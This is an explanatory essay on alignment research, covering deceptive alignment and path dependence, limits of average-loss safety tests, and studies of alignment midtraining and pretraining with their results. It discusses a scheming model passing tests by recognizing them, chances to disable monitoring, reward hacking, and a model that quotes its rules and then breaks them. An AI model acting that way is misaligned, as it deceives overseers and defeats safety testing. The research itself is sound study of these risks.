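Evan Hubinger considers deceptive alignment likely whether training has high or low path dependence. With high path dependence, small differences early in training lead to very different final models, so the order of learning can matter a great deal. With low path dependence, nearly every run ends with the same kind of model, and the question is which of the well-scoring models is simplest.

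Studies of single examples do not show which of these possibilities is true. Separate networks often learn examples in nearly the same order, which makes the course of training easier to predict, but the final model could still depend on that order. In the experiment with brackets, networks that fitted the same training data learned different rules, which is closer to what we would expect if path dependence were high. But those networks were small, and neither rule involved anything like a goal.

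Large language models also complicate these arguments because, before any reinforcement learning, they train on human text that covers both human values and the training of AI systems. A model may therefore have learned what its developers want, and that it is in training, before it has any stable goal. It then matters which of these two pieces of knowledge affects its choices first, and loss curves do not show this.

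### A low average loss shows that a system is safe

Few researchers would explicitly defend this claim, but developers rely on something like it when they cite a model's average score on safety tests as a reason to release it. They are assuming that the tests resemble real use and that a small average error means little harm. Unequal learning is a reason to doubt the second assumption, because the remaining errors may be concentrated in a few kinds of case.

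Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes decisions clarifies when the inference is sound. A setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do much harm. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and fails on ten of them. If each failure costs at most $10, the total is at most $100. With the same average error rate, if each failure could be an irreversible disaster costing $10 billion, the total could reach $100 billion.

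In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep training the system on the decisions it actually faces. When a new kind of situation comes up, the system makes some minor mistakes and training corrects them. Unequal learning slows this correction for rare situations, but the total harm stays small because the situations are rare and each mistake does little harm. That harm may still fall on the same people every time, as with the hair-color classifier that was right about most images but wrong about most of those in its worst group.

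High-stakes decisions require evidence about the worst cases, and ordinary testing provides very little of it. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 decisions, testers need about 300,000 random tests with no failures. That result applies only to situations drawn from the same source as the tests. An attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can use it repeatedly, however rare it was in the test data. A scheming model could also pass all 300,000 tests if it recognized them as tests.

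The best reply is to limit the harm an error can do. If a person has to approve large payments, or if an operator can undo a deletion for 30 days, errors that would have been disasters do little damage, and average performance becomes a better guide to safety. This won't work for every decision, but it turns part of the safety problem into one that ordinary training handles fairly well.

### Predicting text requires learning what produced it

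Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used a similar idea to argue that training on human text need not limit a model to human ability. For example, predicting the experimental results in a scientific paper can be harder than writing them down afterwards.

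The argument can be put in three steps:

1. Text contains traces of the facts, people and processes behind it.
2. A predictor with the lowest possible loss has to use every trace that helps.
3. Training brings models close enough to the lowest possible loss that they use them too.

The second step follows from the definition of cross-entropy, at least for the predictions. A model could in principle match those predictions without working anything like the process that produced the text. Unequal learning puts the third step in doubt.

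Suppose one token in ten million reports the result of an unusual kind of chemical reaction, and understanding the reaction would raise the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of these tokens would fall by 4.5, but the average loss would fall by only 0.00000045. A model with limited capacity may lower its average loss more by learning something else, as Gu and colleagues' models did when invented biographies made up too small a share of the data.

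A defender can answer that the most important processes affect a huge number of texts. Learning addition helps a model predict receipts, exam answers, sports results and tax forms, so the gradients that favor learning it add up across all of them. Larger models also learn rarer facts. The argument is therefore strong for processes that many texts share, but it gives much less reason to expect a model to learn something that only a few texts reveal and that doesn't help predict any others.

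Optimists and pessimists about alignment both argue from the loss. Human values affect almost everything people write, so a model that predicts text well should have learned a lot about them. The same reasoning applies to lying, bargaining and the pursuit of power. The argument supports both conclusions about what the model has learned, but it doesn't establish which of these things will shape the model's behavior.

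### Why rarity does not favor either side

Opportunities to do serious harm, such as a chance to disable a monitoring system unnoticed, are probably rare in training, so few examples train the model either to take them or to refuse them. Its behavior when one arises will depend mostly on what carries over from other situations.

This is partly good news for people who worry about reward-seeking, because stronger selection might have produced a worse model. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain hacks that would have earned more reward, so training could not reinforce those hacks.

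Good behavior can fail to spread for the same reason. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI can follow a "Charter" of rules about fairness and qualifications or choose the cheapest crew. They first trained models on documents about the Charter, a step called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated five of the Charter's seven clauses and tested them on all seven.

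The models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses, but so did control models that had never trained on documents about the Charter. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter 53% of the time after training on the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. Much of this modest gain seems to have come from documents that showed an AI applying the two clauses, since the gain shrank when the researchers replaced them with general descriptions.

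In a second invented setting, a dialect of Python with unusual rules, fine-tuning on half of the rules made the models *less* likely to follow the other half. Anyone who argues that a model will generalize a hidden bad motive from a few examples has to explain why these good rules, which the models had seen described at length, generalized so weakly. The same difficulty applies to safety plans that depend on a model extending good rules to new cases.

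### Measuring the loss on chosen examples

If rare cases matter, developers can measure them separately. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, and a failure raises the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000. The failure then raises the average loss by 0.00005, and testers would need about 1.6 billion independent tokens to get the sampling error down to that size. If they instead collected 100 of the affected tokens, the sampling error would be 0.2 and the difference to detect would be 5. Comparing two models on the same text reduces the 1.6 billion, because much of the variation cancels out, but the targeted test still needs far fewer tokens.

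This requires knowing which examples to collect. Some choices are obvious, such as requests to bypass oversight or take irreversible actions. Testers could find others in records of individual examples, including groups that the model learns late or keeps forgetting. They also have to decide what to measure. A low loss on refusals of harmful requests shows that the model predicts refusals well, but it may still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish. In Google's run, hacking would have appeared to become much rarer if testers had measured only the model's reasoning.

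### Adding text about AI to the training data

Developers can also change how often the relevant examples appear. Language models train on many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from this text to predict such behavior from AIs, it may behave the same way when told that it is an AI. This possibility is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They started with about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For one model, they removed most of the text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in difficult situations chose either the aligned or the misaligned action. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose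 the misaligned one.

| Training text | Scenarios related to the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the better test, because Tice and colleagues had not written documents for those scenarios. Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. But guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text may mostly mean that a fairly weak model had no clear preference, which would also explain why adding misaligned examples changed so little. The low rates in the last row are much harder to explain by guessing.

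The difference persisted after further training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with added aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Adding aligned documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

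After the later training stages, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for a model trained on aligned documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% for one trained on them only in the final 1%, even though the second model needed about a tenth as many added tokens. This fits the evidence that late data can have more influence on a finished model. But the added documents also made up half of the text in that final stage, compared with 1% in the full run, so the result could come from the concentration as well as the timing. Separating the two effects would require training models on the same number of documents, at the same concentration, at different points in pretraining.

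Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not test reinforcement learning or multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses these gaps with larger models. According to Baines and colleagues, it found that the effects tend to disappear during training for reasoning and do not clearly improve behavior in realistic tests. But they also cite work at Anthropic in which documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behavior on new agent tasks, even after reinforcement learning. The studies used different documents and training methods, so it is unclear which difference matters.

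Baines and colleagues' main experiment may explain some of the disagreement. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the Charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the two conflicted and the cheapest crew was correct. This model followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

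Those 164 examples had the same nominal weight as the others. They had so much influence because the remaining 98% fitted both motivations equally well. The effect was smaller in the other direction. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favored the Charter. A bias towards simple rules might account for the difference, since finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while the Charter has several rules to check in order.

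Reinforcement learning also weakened the Charter's influence, even without conflicting examples. In a version of Gemma that did not write out its reasoning, midtraining raised the rate of Charter choices over the control by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Another version, which did write out its reasoning, sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.

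Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change caused by the 164 examples. The two fine-tuned models explained and endorsed the Charter about equally often, although one followed it seven times as often as the other. Developers who rely on alignment documents therefore need to test what a model does when its motivations conflict, and to check the fine-tuning data for examples that contradict the documents. Someone who spot-checked 50 of the 8,192 examples at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the 164.
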